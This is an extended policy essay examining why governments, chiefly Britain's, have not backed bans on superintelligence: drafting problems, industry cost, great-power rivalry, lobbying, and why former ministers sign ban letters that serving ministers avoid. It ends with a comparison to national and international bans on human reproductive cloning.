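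A clear definition matters more when people could go to prison for life, as under ControlAI's draft, than when a company faces a fine. Both ban bills have real drafting problems, but ministers could borrow the test in the British offence, which depends on what a tool is made for, and punish only deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. Such a law would be much clearer than the existing drafts, though easier to evade. A minister who objected only to the drafting would presumably say what definition would be acceptable. None appears to have done so, which suggests that a better definition would not be enough to win the government over.

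### The cost to domestic industry

Governments have mostly chosen red lines that cost their own companies little. Where a rule would have burdened an influential group, it came with exceptions. For example, European police may still use live facial recognition to look for a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, because member states insisted on it during the negotiations. A ban on superintelligence would fall mainly on a few very valuable companies, which have strong reason to resist it, while the benefits would be spread across everyone. Political scientists have long expected laws of that kind to be hard to pass.

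British ministers also worry about how regulation would affect the AI industry Britain hopes to have. In the Lords in February, Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might follow California in requiring developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before release. According to Hansard, Lord Leong replied by talking about the government's unit for investing in British AI and its plan to teach 10 million people AI skills. Publishing an assessment would cost a large company very little, so his reluctance to discuss even that suggests the government is also worried about how regulation would look to investors.

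Cost to industry is a much weaker explanation for countries without leading AI companies. Kenya, Iceland and Moldova would lose no major developer if they banned superintelligence. All three signed the September call for testing and oversight, but none is known to have proposed a ban. A national ban there would achieve almost nothing, which explains why they haven't passed one, but they could ask for a treaty at little cost to their own companies.

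Governments may fear losing access to AI's benefits. The September signatories wanted to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and delegates discussed shared pools of computing hardware for poorer countries. Governments still seeking advanced AI may reasonably suspect that a global ban would keep the countries now ahead in AI permanently ahead. This explanation is speculative, but it fits these governments' stated priorities better than a wish to protect domestic AI companies, which they lack.

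### Rivals

If fear of rivals drives these decisions, governments will probably accept rules that are worth having whatever a rival does, and resist those that might give the rival an advantage. This explains the failure in Geneva much better than the narrowness of the proposed treaty does. A country that gave up autonomous weapons might face an enemy that hadn't. But an American president loses very little by keeping nuclear decisions in human hands, even if China secretly doesn't.

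It also fits what American officials say. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026) quotes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, summarising Trump's position as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". Støre wanted new controls, so he is not a neutral source, but Trump has said much the same himself.

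Rivalry explains less about Britain and Canada, which aren't close to winning any race to superintelligence. If they objected only because they feared falling behind, they should welcome a treaty that stopped all the competitors at once. Both have called for international standards, but neither has called for an international ban. They may think the United States would refuse and that asking would only lose them goodwill. In that case, the rivalry between the United States and China still holds them back indirectly.

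### Dependence on the United States

At a June summit in Washington, the State Department official Jacob Helberg presented US partners with a declaration urging governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). If dependence on the United States explains why governments won't ban superintelligence, its close allies would also avoid lesser measures that Washington dislikes.

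A wish to please Washington does not fully explain why governments have not supported a ban. Twelve of the 20 countries on the September list are American treaty allies, including Canada, Germany and Australia, yet they called for compulsory testing and for exploring a new international institution only months after Helberg's declaration. China has far less reason to please Washington, and it does not support a ban either.

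Britain's dependence on developers' models may still explain some of its caution, since Reynolds feared that developers would withhold them. Britain was also missing from the September list, although it joined the Paris Call. Its absence may have other causes, since the September statement remained open for more leaders to sign. Fear of losing access explains, at most, how far Britain is willing to go beyond its allies.

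### Uncertainty about timing

Governments might be waiting until superintelligence looks closer. If so, they would prefer arrangements that take effect later, and the September leaders' plan to meet when AI passes certain thresholds is one such arrangement. Ministers would also become more willing to legislate as evidence grew that superintelligence was getting closer.

British ministers have not so far backed a ban, although they now describe the danger much more seriously. Governments can take years to change a policy, so a few months of inaction doesn't rule this explanation out. It would be much less convincing if superintelligence seemed imminent and they still refused.

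The nuclear statement also shows that governments will sometimes act before a danger exists, since Biden and Xi made it before any country had handed its nuclear weapons over to AI. They gave up little by acting early, though, while an early ban on superintelligence could require governments to give up a great deal. Uncertainty probably matters mainly because it makes that sacrifice harder to justify.

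### Who meets ministers

AI companies have far more contact with British ministers than ControlAI has. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The technology department held 314 of these meetings, about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined.

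The authors have ties to ControlAI, which gives them an interest in showing that the campaign is outnumbered. But they used the government's disclosures of ministers' meetings and the official register of lobbyists, which others can check. The total is a minimum, because the records leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers.

Comparing 530 with one is misleading for other reasons. The first figure covers more than 50 organisations, while the second covers only ControlAI, a small campaign that had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers rather than ministers. The technology department's ratio of 8.7 industry voices to every other voice is a fairer measure of the imbalance, but it doesn't account for what was discussed. A company that came to talk about planning permission for a data centre counts the same as one that came to argue against regulation. Meeting technology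 companies is also part of a technology minister's job.

If access shaped policy, ministers would tend to accept policies that companies find tolerable. The Paris Call fits this pattern, since the companies signed it. But Altman and Amodei told the Security Council in September that governments had to set safeguards, and Amodei asked for common testing standards, yet Reynolds was still resisting compulsory tests in December. Companies may be less enthusiastic about regulation in private than in public, or ministers may be more anxious about growth than the companies are. The number of meetings is consistent with either explanation. It shows that ministers hear much more from industry than from its critics, but not that they would support a ban if they heard equally from both.

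### Weapons that states gave up early

The need for inspections might also make a ban on superintelligence unusually difficult. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that a rival can use. An inspector who could confirm that an AI company wasn't building superintelligence might learn a great deal about how its best models work, and states that fear each other would hesitate to allow that.

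In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier disarmament campaigns. They point out that a treaty can name landmines because they are distinct objects, while autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. A ban on superintelligence would face the same problem, since superintelligence would probably emerge from general models that companies also use for ordinary work.

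States have nonetheless agreed to ban some weapons before anyone used them widely. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It forbids using such lasers in war or transferring them, but not developing them. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs, even though these can blind people by accident. As with the British offence, defining the ban by purpose protected the legitimate uses governments cared about.

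The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to what campaigners want because it bans development, though it too allows work with a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. This precedent suggests that rival powers can agree to such a ban but might not obey it.

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. This was fairly easy for President Nixon because his officials had concluded that the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. Campaigners are making a similar case to governments when they argue that nobody could control a superintelligence well enough to benefit from it.

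## Why former officials sign what sitting ministers avoid

The British government refused to back Sobel's bill in September 2026, but 15 former ministers signed the letter supporting it, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to a count Stan took from *The Guardian*. No serving minister appears to have signed. The former ministers' support for a ban is more impressive because they know from running departments how hard it is to pass and enforce a law. But they may have signed mainly because they no longer have to run a department.

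### Who has signed

ControlAI's supporter list gives a former ministerial post only for Viscount Camrose, but the other signatories' careers are public. At least 20 of the people on the May 2026 list had been ministers in a UK government, and another four had been government whips, who also count as ministers.

| Document | What it asks for | Former office-holders | Serving ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
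| ControlAI's UK statement (list of May 2026) | Binding regulation | At least 20 former UK ministers, four former whips and Butler | Naomi Long, justice minister in Northern Ireland |
| Future of Life Institute's statement (October 2025) | A prohibition until two conditions hold | No full count; several prominent ones | None among the prominent names |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement (June 2026) | An international ban | Three former cabinet ministers among the published names | None among the published names |
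| Letter to Andy Burnham (September 2026) | A British ban and an international agreement | 15 former ministers and Butler | None reported |

The political figures CyberScoop named as signatories of the October 2025 statement had all left office. They were Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the US armed forces; and Steve Bannon. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The statement has more than 100,000 signatures, which could include a serving minister's, but a head of government's signature would surely have made the news.

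In Canada, where the Liberals are in power, all three Liberals on the published lists had served in cabinet. After leaving cabinet, they opposed their own government's caution.

Former ministers make up about a fifth of the signatories of the British letter, which calls for prohibition, and between a fifth and a quarter of the Westminster signatories of the milder statement, which calls for regulation. If experience of government made people wary of a ban in particular, the share of former ministers should be clearly lower on the letter, but it is only slightly lower. Still, most of the several hundred living former British ministers have signed neither document.

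### Why a minister can't simply add a name

Collective responsibility is the convention that members of a government may argue in private but must support its decisions in public. It covers junior ministers and whips as well as the cabinet. A minister who can't support a decision is expected to resign, as Lord Hunt did from the health department in 2003 over the invasion of Iraq. Civil servants have a separate duty of political impartiality, so Butler couldn't have signed such a letter while he ran the civil service.

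The government declined to support Sobel's bill on 8 September, so a minister who signed the letter three days later would have been openly opposing government policy. Even signing the UK statement would have been awkward for a minister. It asks only for what Labour had promised, but signing it would have implied that colleagues were breaking that promise.

Long is an exception because she signed while in office. She became Northern Ireland's justice minister in February 2024, months before ControlAI approached any legislators. She also leads the Alliance Party, and three other Alliance politicians are on the list. Northern Ireland's government is a compulsory coalition of rival parties whose ministers often disagree in public, and London is responsible for national security. Long could therefore sign without contradicting an agreed policy or taking on any duty to regulate AI. Her case fits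 the idea that the constraints of office keep ministers from signing, but it doesn't show whether the need for unity or the pressure to act deters them more.

Collective responsibility can't explain the government's policy itself. A prime minister has more power than anyone else to change that policy or to suspend the convention. Keir Starmer suspended it for the assisted dying bill in 2024, when cabinet ministers voted on both sides. Burnham could have let ministers decide for themselves whether to support Sobel, but there is no sign that he considered it.

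Leaders in office sign public statements about AI when the content suits them. In September, 20 of them signed one calling for compulsory testing. Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI, published by the Prime Minister's Office, is almost as sweeping as anything the former ministers endorsed, but it leaves him free to decide later what it requires.

### Camrose as minister and as signatory

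Camrose was Britain's first minister for AI, from 2023 until the Conservatives lost power in July 2024. In November 2023 he told a *Financial Times* conference that there would be no AI law "in the short term" and warned that regulating too early could hold back innovation. The following March, speaking for the government, he declined to support a bill by Lord Holmes, a fellow Conservative, to create an AI regulator.

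He later signed the statement supporting binding regulation, and ControlAI lists him near the top of its page as "Former Minister for AI".

Camrose's apparent reversal is mainly a change of timing. In February 2024 his department had said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better. AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so he could consistently have believed that it was too early to legislate in 2023 but not in 2025. He had also moved to the opposition, so he gave up very little by signing a statement that criticises a Labour government for breaking a Labour promise.

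Camrose did not call for a ban either. He could have requested the definition and standards he asked for in the Lords in January 2026 while he was a minister, without embarrassing anyone. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that leaving office makes it easier to ask for legislation sooner, but it isn't a case of a minister who privately wanted superintelligence outlawed.

As Labour's technology spokesman in February 2024, Peter Kyle said that a Labour government would replace voluntary agreements on sharing AI test results with a legal duty. He then ran the technology department for 14 months without introducing a bill to do so. Camrose, by contrast, became keener on legislation after losing office. The two belong to different parties, which suggests that being in office affected their approach to legislation more than party ideology did.

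### Those who crossed over more recently

Hunt was an energy minister in Starmer's government until May 2025. By January 2026 he was asking the Lords about an international moratorium, and a few weeks later he argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the way to a pause. He doesn't seem to have said anything similar as a minister. This is consistent with collective responsibility, but he may simply not have thought much about superintelligence while he was working on energy.

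Darren Jones, a senior Cabinet Office minister under Starmer, left the government in July 2026. He soon wrote to Burnham, the UN secretary-general and the head of the OECD, asking for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as adding that he did not want "a ban on innovation". Leaving office seems to have made Jones more outspoken, but he still asked for regulated development when he was free to call for a ban.

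Liz Kendall and Kyle, who both ran the technology department under Starmer, left the government at the same time. They had more opportunity than almost anyone to learn what the AI Security Institute was finding. Stan's report names only a handful of the September letter's signatories, and neither of them is included. If either publicly supported a ban, that would be much stronger evidence than a signature from someone who left office decades ago.

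It is harder to draw conclusions from signatories who later joined the government. The Labour MP Michael Wheeler, who became an assistant whip in July, is the only person on both ControlAI's May list and the government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Whips persuade their party's MPs to vote with the government, and this government opposed Sobel's bill. It isn't clear whether Wheeler has withdrawn his support. His silence would reveal little about his views, because whips by custom rarely speak in debates.

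Heledd Fychan of Plaid Cymru was on the list before she became culture minister and chief whip in the new Welsh cabinet in May 2026. She doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn her support since. The Welsh government has no power to ban superintelligence, so she could probably stay on the list as safely as Long can.

### Promises that somebody has to keep

Even a minister who was free to sign might not want to. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who has never been a minister, says success would mean serious investment in British AI and official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". Unlike a campaigner, a minister who promised guardrails would have to say what they were, find time for a bill, and deal with the American government and companies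 if they objected.

Australia's policy on nuclear weapons is a good test of this explanation. In 2018 Anthony Albanese, then in opposition, persuaded the Labor Party's conference to commit a future Labor government to joining the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The commitment had conditions, including attention to how disarmament would be verified. Albanese became prime minister in May 2022. Later that year Australia abstained at the UN instead of voting against the treaty, and the American embassy in Canberra warned publicly that joining would be incompatible with US nuclear protection. Three years after Albanese took office, he still had not signed the treaty.

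Party discipline can't explain why Albanese didn't join the treaty as prime minister, because he led the party and it had adopted his policy. There is also little sign that he had changed his mind about nuclear weapons. The simplest explanation is that joining became much harder once he was the person who would have to do it. The change in Australia's vote suggests that his earlier support still had a small effect.

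### The 2020 letter on nuclear weapons

The closest parallel to the superintelligence letters is an open letter that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons published on 21 September 2020. In it, 56 former presidents, prime ministers, foreign ministers and defence ministers urged governments to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They came from 20 NATO countries, Japan and South Korea, all of which rely on American nuclear protection and had stayed out of the treaty. The signatories included two former NATO secretaries-general, Javier Solana and Willy Claes, and Ban Ki-moon, who had been South Korea's foreign minister before leading the UN.

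The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 other countries had ratified it. Five years after the letter, no NATO member had joined. Germany and Norway, among others, sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022. This was a small concession to supporters at home, but both governments made clear they wouldn't sign.

None of the signatories came from the United States, Britain or France, the three NATO members with their own nuclear weapons. The letter therefore shows that dozens of former leaders would give up an ally's weapons, but it isn't evidence that former leaders would give up their own country's. The call to ban superintelligence differs in that two of its signatories, Rice and Mullen, come from the United States, the country with the most to lose from a ban.

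The 2020 letter is also weaker evidence of a change of heart than it looks. UN members adopted the treaty only in 2017, long after most of the signatories had left office, so few of them had to accept or reject it as ministers. Likewise, a former defence secretary who supports a ban on superintelligence today did not reject one in 2007, because nobody was proposing it.

Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, is a better example of someone whose position changed. In 2007 he helped persuade the Commons to renew Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear weapons. Six years later, out of office, he argued that Britain no longer needed to keep a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) argued for banning superintelligence. Like Sobel, he argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control,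 and adds that humanity has so far been lucky with nuclear weapons and can't count on the same luck with AI.

Browne's argument deserves attention because thinking about deterrence was part of his job, but a career in defence doesn't qualify anyone to settle whether people could control superintelligence.

### Research on people who leave office

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the habit of turning against nuclear weapons late in a career "retirement syndrome". Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the American nuclear navy, told Congress in 1982, as he was leaving, that he would sink all the nuclear-powered ships if he could. Lifton did not measure how common this change of mind is, and memorable stories like Rickover's don't show it either, because officials who retire with their opinions unchanged rarely attract attention.

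Studies of voting allow a better comparison, though they concern legislators. *The Rejected, the Ejected, and the Dejected* (Benedetto and Hix, 2007) examined rebellions by Labour MPs between 2001 and 2005. MPs who had lost ministerial jobs, or had never held one and had little prospect of getting one, were more likely to vote against the government. Party leaders keep backbenchers loyal partly through the hope of promotion, which works poorly on people who have already served as ministers. The three Canadian Liberals fit this pattern well.

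American research is less consistent. John Lott and Stephen Bronars found in 1993 that members of Congress hardly changed how they voted in their last term, when they no longer needed to please voters. Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders used a different method in *Severing the Electoral Connection* (2000) and found that departing members did change. Giving up career ambitions may therefore affect politicians' behavior more than no longer facing elections.

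The British signatures are weak evidence that peers sign because they are freer to. Of the 20 former ministers on ControlAI's list, 15 sit in the Lords, where members don't have to win elections and whips have little leverage. But peers overall were no more likely than MPs to sign, because the Westminster names divide almost equally between the two groups and the Lords is the larger House. The former ministers on the list are probably mostly peers because many former ministers end up in the Lords.

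Ordinary opposition politics explains more. Thirteen of the 20 had served as Conservative ministers, and Labour was in power by the time ControlAI asked for their support, so they could criticise the government without being disloyal to their own party. This doesn't make them insincere, and six of the other seven were Labour, but a list compiled under a Conservative government would probably have looked different.

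### Did they learn something in office?

Most of the signatories are unlikely to know something alarming, although campaigners would like the public to infer that former ministers do. Butler retired from the civil service in 1998, and Browne left the defence ministry in 2008. Only about six of the 20 former ministers held office after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and only Camrose and Sir John Whittingdale worked in the technology department during that time.

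The former officials learned some of what they know about superintelligence from the campaign itself. Hunt opened the January debate by thanking ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Sitting ministers, by contrast, can read the AI Security Institute's confidential findings. If inside knowledge were the main reason to support a ban, serving technology ministers should be the first to want one, and they should become more vocal as soon as they leave office. Kyle and Kendall have given no clear sign of doing so.

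Former officials do have experience of how governments handle danger. Butler chaired the 2004 inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which found that the government had presented thin evidence as firmer than it was. That gives him good reason to be suspicious of exaggerated threats, so his support for a ban counts for more than an average peer's. But it is still a judgement about whether the warnings are credible enough to act on, and he has no special knowledge of whether the bill would work.

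### Whom the campaigns and newspapers choose

Former ministers are also useful to a campaign. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that Browne and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, were among the leaders of a push by more than 100 parliamentarians, and *The Guardian* counted the former ministers on the September letter. About three-quarters of the signatories at Westminster have never served in government, so a reader who sees only the best-known names will overestimate how many have.

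ControlAI may have approached former ministers more often for the same reason, or worked harder to persuade them. lgonza attributes the signatures almost entirely to cold outreach, but doesn't break the meetings down by whether the politician had been a minister. Without that breakdown, it is unclear whether former ministers were more willing to sign or the campaign simply approached them more often.

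The signatures are good evidence that supporting a ban has become respectable among experienced politicians of several parties, which it hardly was when ControlAI started. A minister who wanted to move towards a ban could cite Butler and Browne to deflect criticism. But the signatures are poor evidence of what the same people would do in government, as Albanese's record suggests, and no evidence that serving ministers secretly agree.

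Former officials can sometimes change what leaders say. In January 2007 the former American secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn called for a world free of nuclear weapons. President Obama adopted that goal in a speech in Prague two years later. But in 2016 his administration voted against starting negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and urged its NATO allies to do the same.

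## Bans on human reproductive cloning as a precedent

Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of human beings, and nobody is known to have cloned one. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can therefore cite cloning as a technology that legislators outlawed before anyone had made it work. But cloning was easier to ban than superintelligence in almost every respect, and it is uncertain how much the laws had to do with the result.

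### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all of its DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. The egg can then start dividing like a fertilised egg. The embryo has almost the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used this method to produce Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996.

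In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb to grow into a child. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. They hope to use the cells to study or treat disease. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that people who think human life begins at fertilisation regard research cloning as reproductive too. Because both uses start with the same kind of embryo, legislators who agreed about cloned babies could still disagree about the law.

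### Britain bans the wrong method

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. The committee reported in 1984, ministers published their proposals in 1987, and Parliament passed a law in 1990, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

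Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo without a licence. The Act also lists things that no licence can authorise, including keeping an embryo for more than 14 days and cloning by replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with one from another person or embryo.

Parliament had therefore banned human cloning six years before Dolly, but it had wrongly assumed that the new nucleus would be put into an embryo. The Roslin scientists put it into an unfertilised egg. The Act also defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning by nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation.

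Ruth Deech, who chaired the licensing authority, described both problems in March 1997, soon after the news about Dolly, but saw no need to rush (Deech, 1997, *Cradle of legislation*). Any clinic that used a donor's egg already needed a licence, and the authority would not give one for cloning. Government lawyers also advised that a court would consider the Act's purpose rather than read its definition literally.

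In July 2001 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, then a junior health minister, told the Lords that human reproductive cloning could not happen in Britain because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority would refuse to license it. He promised to put the ban into law "as soon as parliamentary time allows" (Hansard, *HL Deb 04 July 2001 vol 626 cc816-9*, 2001). In January 2026 he opened the Lords debate on a moratorium on superintelligence.

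### A new law in nineteen days

The Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to destroying embryos, took the government to court for a ruling that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. It hoped Parliament would then ban them altogether. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover them, so for the time being anyone in Britain could make and implant a cloned embryo without a licence.

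Ministers then quickly found the parliamentary time, introducing a bill in the Lords six days after the ruling. The Lords passed it on 26 November and the Commons on 29 November, and it became law on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's notes on the Act.

The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* makes it a crime to place in a woman any human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". This is the Act's only offence, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

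The drafters could be so brief because every lawful pregnancy, including those from fertility treatment, began with a sperm and an egg. They could define the forbidden embryo as one not created by fertilisation, without describing cloning. Hunt told peers that the bill avoided the word "cloning" because it meant different things to different people, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001). A court would have to decide only how the embryo was made and whether the defendant had put it in a woman, not how closely the child resembled anyone or what the doctor had hoped to achieve.

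Peers complained that a law this narrow left gaps. Baroness Knight listed several, including using artificial wombs, implanting cloned embryos in animals and exporting the embryos to foreign clinics. Lord Brennan wanted to ban the "preparatory acts" of creating and keeping the embryos as well. His amendment was equivalent to the rules on precursors in the superintelligence bills. The government opposed the amendment because it intended to let scientists continue creating cloned embryos for research.

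Baroness Walmsley called the bill "either too little, far too late, or unnecessary", and the courts soon gave some support to the view that it was unnecessary. In January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the High Court's ruling and held that the 1990 Act did cover cloned embryos. The law lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Lord Steyn reasoned that courts should normally apply an Act to present-day conditions, including those its drafters did not foresee.

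The ruling is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to define superintelligence, because it shows that a court can read an outdated definition broadly if Parliament's purpose is clear. But the case was about whether scientists needed a licence. A judge would probably be more reluctant to read a definition broadly to send someone to prison for life.

Parliament replaced the 2001 Act in 2008 with a law that defines which embryos a doctor may place in a woman, rather than which are banned. The embryo must come from a permitted egg and permitted sperm and have unaltered DNA. The law forbids all others, including any made by methods not yet invented. Ministers can allow exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through DNA outside the nucleus. Parliament approved such treatment in 2015, although it involves moving a nucleus from one egg or embryo to another, much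 as cloning does.

### Other bans, and a quarrel over research

Germany also legislated in 1990. Its Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime to produce a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus or a person, living or dead. The offence is complete once the embryo exists, so the law restricts research as well as reproduction. The wording has its own weakness, because some DNA lies outside the nucleus, as Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, reminded peers in 2001. A clone made by Dolly's method gets that DNA from the egg, and German lawyers have disagreed about whether its genetic information is "the same".

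In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation much larger than the EU, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". The Australian Parliament described it as the first binding international instrument against reproductive cloning. By 2017, according to Langlois, 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it. Britain and Germany had not, though both had national bans.

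The United States never passed a federal ban, even though hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies. The House of Representatives voted for one in July 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. Both bills would also have banned cloning for research, and neither passed the Senate. Some senators would not ban research that might help people with diabetes or Parkinson's disease. Others would not vote for a narrower ban because it would let scientists create and destroy embryos, and each group could block the other's bill. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* surveys the bills that followed Dolly and reports that none became law.

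The same dispute over research cloning defeated a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning alone. An association of 63 science academies supported this approach and wanted research cloning to stay legal, according to Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The American delegate opposed a ban that would prohibit cloned babies but allow cloned embryos "for immediate destruction", which he called "an equal affront to human life and dignity". He is quoted in *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, a report by C-Fam, a group that opposed all cloning.

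After four years, the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which it adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it, even though this wording lets a government allow cloning for research if it sees no such conflict.

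UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a binding convention. The group withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and restored it in 2010. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, reports that American delegates were perplexed to find the idea "back on the table". UNESCO dropped the proposal in 2011 without a decision. In 2015 its committees agreed that a ban was needed, but no convention had followed by the time Langlois wrote.

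National governments were much more successful at banning reproductive cloning. *Stem Cell Statute in Jordan*, a 2020 paper, cites a survey of 50 countries, all of which prohibited reproductive cloning, 45 by law and five through guidelines. Only 37 also prohibited cloning for research. The survey covers about a quarter of the world's countries and may underrepresent those without any policy on embryos, so the share of all countries that prohibit reproductive cloning is probably lower.

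Almost everyone in the cloning debates in Congress and at the United Nations wanted to prevent cloned babies, but they got neither a federal law nor a treaty because one side insisted on also banning an earlier step that the other side valued. The Sanders–Casar bill takes a similar risk by combining a ban on superintelligence with restrictions on its precursors and a pause. Some legislators who would vote for the ban on superintelligence may reject the whole bill because of the other provisions.

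Britain avoided this problem in 2001 by banning only the final step. Baroness Warnock thought the narrow ban would even help research, since opponents could no longer argue that the research would lead to cloned babies. A narrow ban on superintelligence might likewise make the public more comfortable with ordinary AI. But campaigners want to restrict the precursors to superintelligence because they think acting at the final step would be too late, a difficulty that Hunt's bill didn't have.

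Australia banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2002, then allowed research cloning in 2006 with a 14-day limit on embryo development, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*. Reproductive cloning remained banned. A broad ban on precursors to superintelligence could be relaxed in the same way once legislators knew which precursors were safe.

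### How peers used Warnock in 2026

Baroness Harding, who introduced the Warnock comparison on 8 January, began by saying she understood the usual objection to legislating, the fear that "technologists and technology will simply go elsewhere" (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 26 January she asked ministers to set up a commission like Warnock's to establish an ethical framework for superintelligence. The minister praised the AI Security Institute's research but did not offer a commission (Westminster Brief).

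Hunt took up the comparison three days later. He said Warnock had settled the public's worries and her framework had become "a national competitive advantage" for Britain in fertility research and treatment. Lord Clement-Jones added that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it. Lord Tarassenko also supported Harding's commission, but as an alternative to a moratorium, according to Hansard.

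Warnock's work is a better precedent for Tarassenko's proposal than for Hunt's. Her committee recommended that embryo research continue under licence, within a firm limit. In AI policy terms, this was binding regulation with a red line. The 2001 Act is a much closer precedent for a prohibition. Hunt had taken it through the Lords himself but did not mention it in his speech.

The 14-day limit that peers admired was probably easy to accept partly because for decades it did not restrict any research. In 2016 two laboratories kept human embryos alive for almost 14 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped listing research beyond 14 days as forbidden, and in 2024 the British regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days. Parliament has not changed the limit, but pressure to extend it grew quickly once it began to restrict researchers.

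Timing is another problem. Britain took eight years to go from Warnock's appointment to an Act. If Lord Fairfax is right that perhaps five years remain to act on superintelligence, a process that long would finish too late. Parliament moved much faster in 2001, but by then it had been discussing embryos for almost twenty years.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The act to be banned was clearer for cloning than it is for superintelligence. When the UK Parliament banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, Dolly the sheep was alive, and scientists had published the method used to clone her. Drafters of a superintelligence ban have no existing system or published method to study.

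Even with that advantage, the cloning laws have needed fixes. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*, a 2025 paper, describes a newer gap. Scientists may one day be able to make an egg and a sperm from one person's cells and combine them to give that person a child with no other parent. The Australian and Singaporean bans would not prevent this, because the embryo would come from fertilisation. Britain's list of permitted embryos would probably prevent it, because it also restricts where the egg and sperm may come from.

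An AI law built on the British model would ban every system above some measurable level unless a regulator had approved it. Legislators would not have to define superintelligence, but the regulator would have the kind of discretion that critics of the American bill dislike.

Few people stood to make money from human cloning. Lord Brennan told peers of one organisation that claimed to have 200 applicants ready to pay up to $200,000 each. He called this "big business", but even if the claim was true, the total would have been at most $40 million. No established industry depended on cloning babies, and most infertile couples had other treatments. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence.

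Cloning had no military value either. A cloned soldier would take 18 years to grow up and would be no stronger than the original, so Britain could ban cloning without worrying about what China or Russia did. Hunt acknowledged in January that the great powers have "a major motivation" to seek a military advantage from AI.

The moral consensus on cloning was unusually strong. The Bishop of Oxford, who chaired a Lords inquiry into stem cell research, said in 2001 that the inquiry had heard no witness in favour of reproductive cloning. Some people elsewhere dissented. Gillott (2001), in *Phoney debate about cloning*, blamed a "boo-word culture" for the state of the argument, and some ethicists defended cloning as a matter of reproductive freedom. But Langlois found that both sides mostly agreed it would be wrong to try cloning yet, because of the danger to mother and child.

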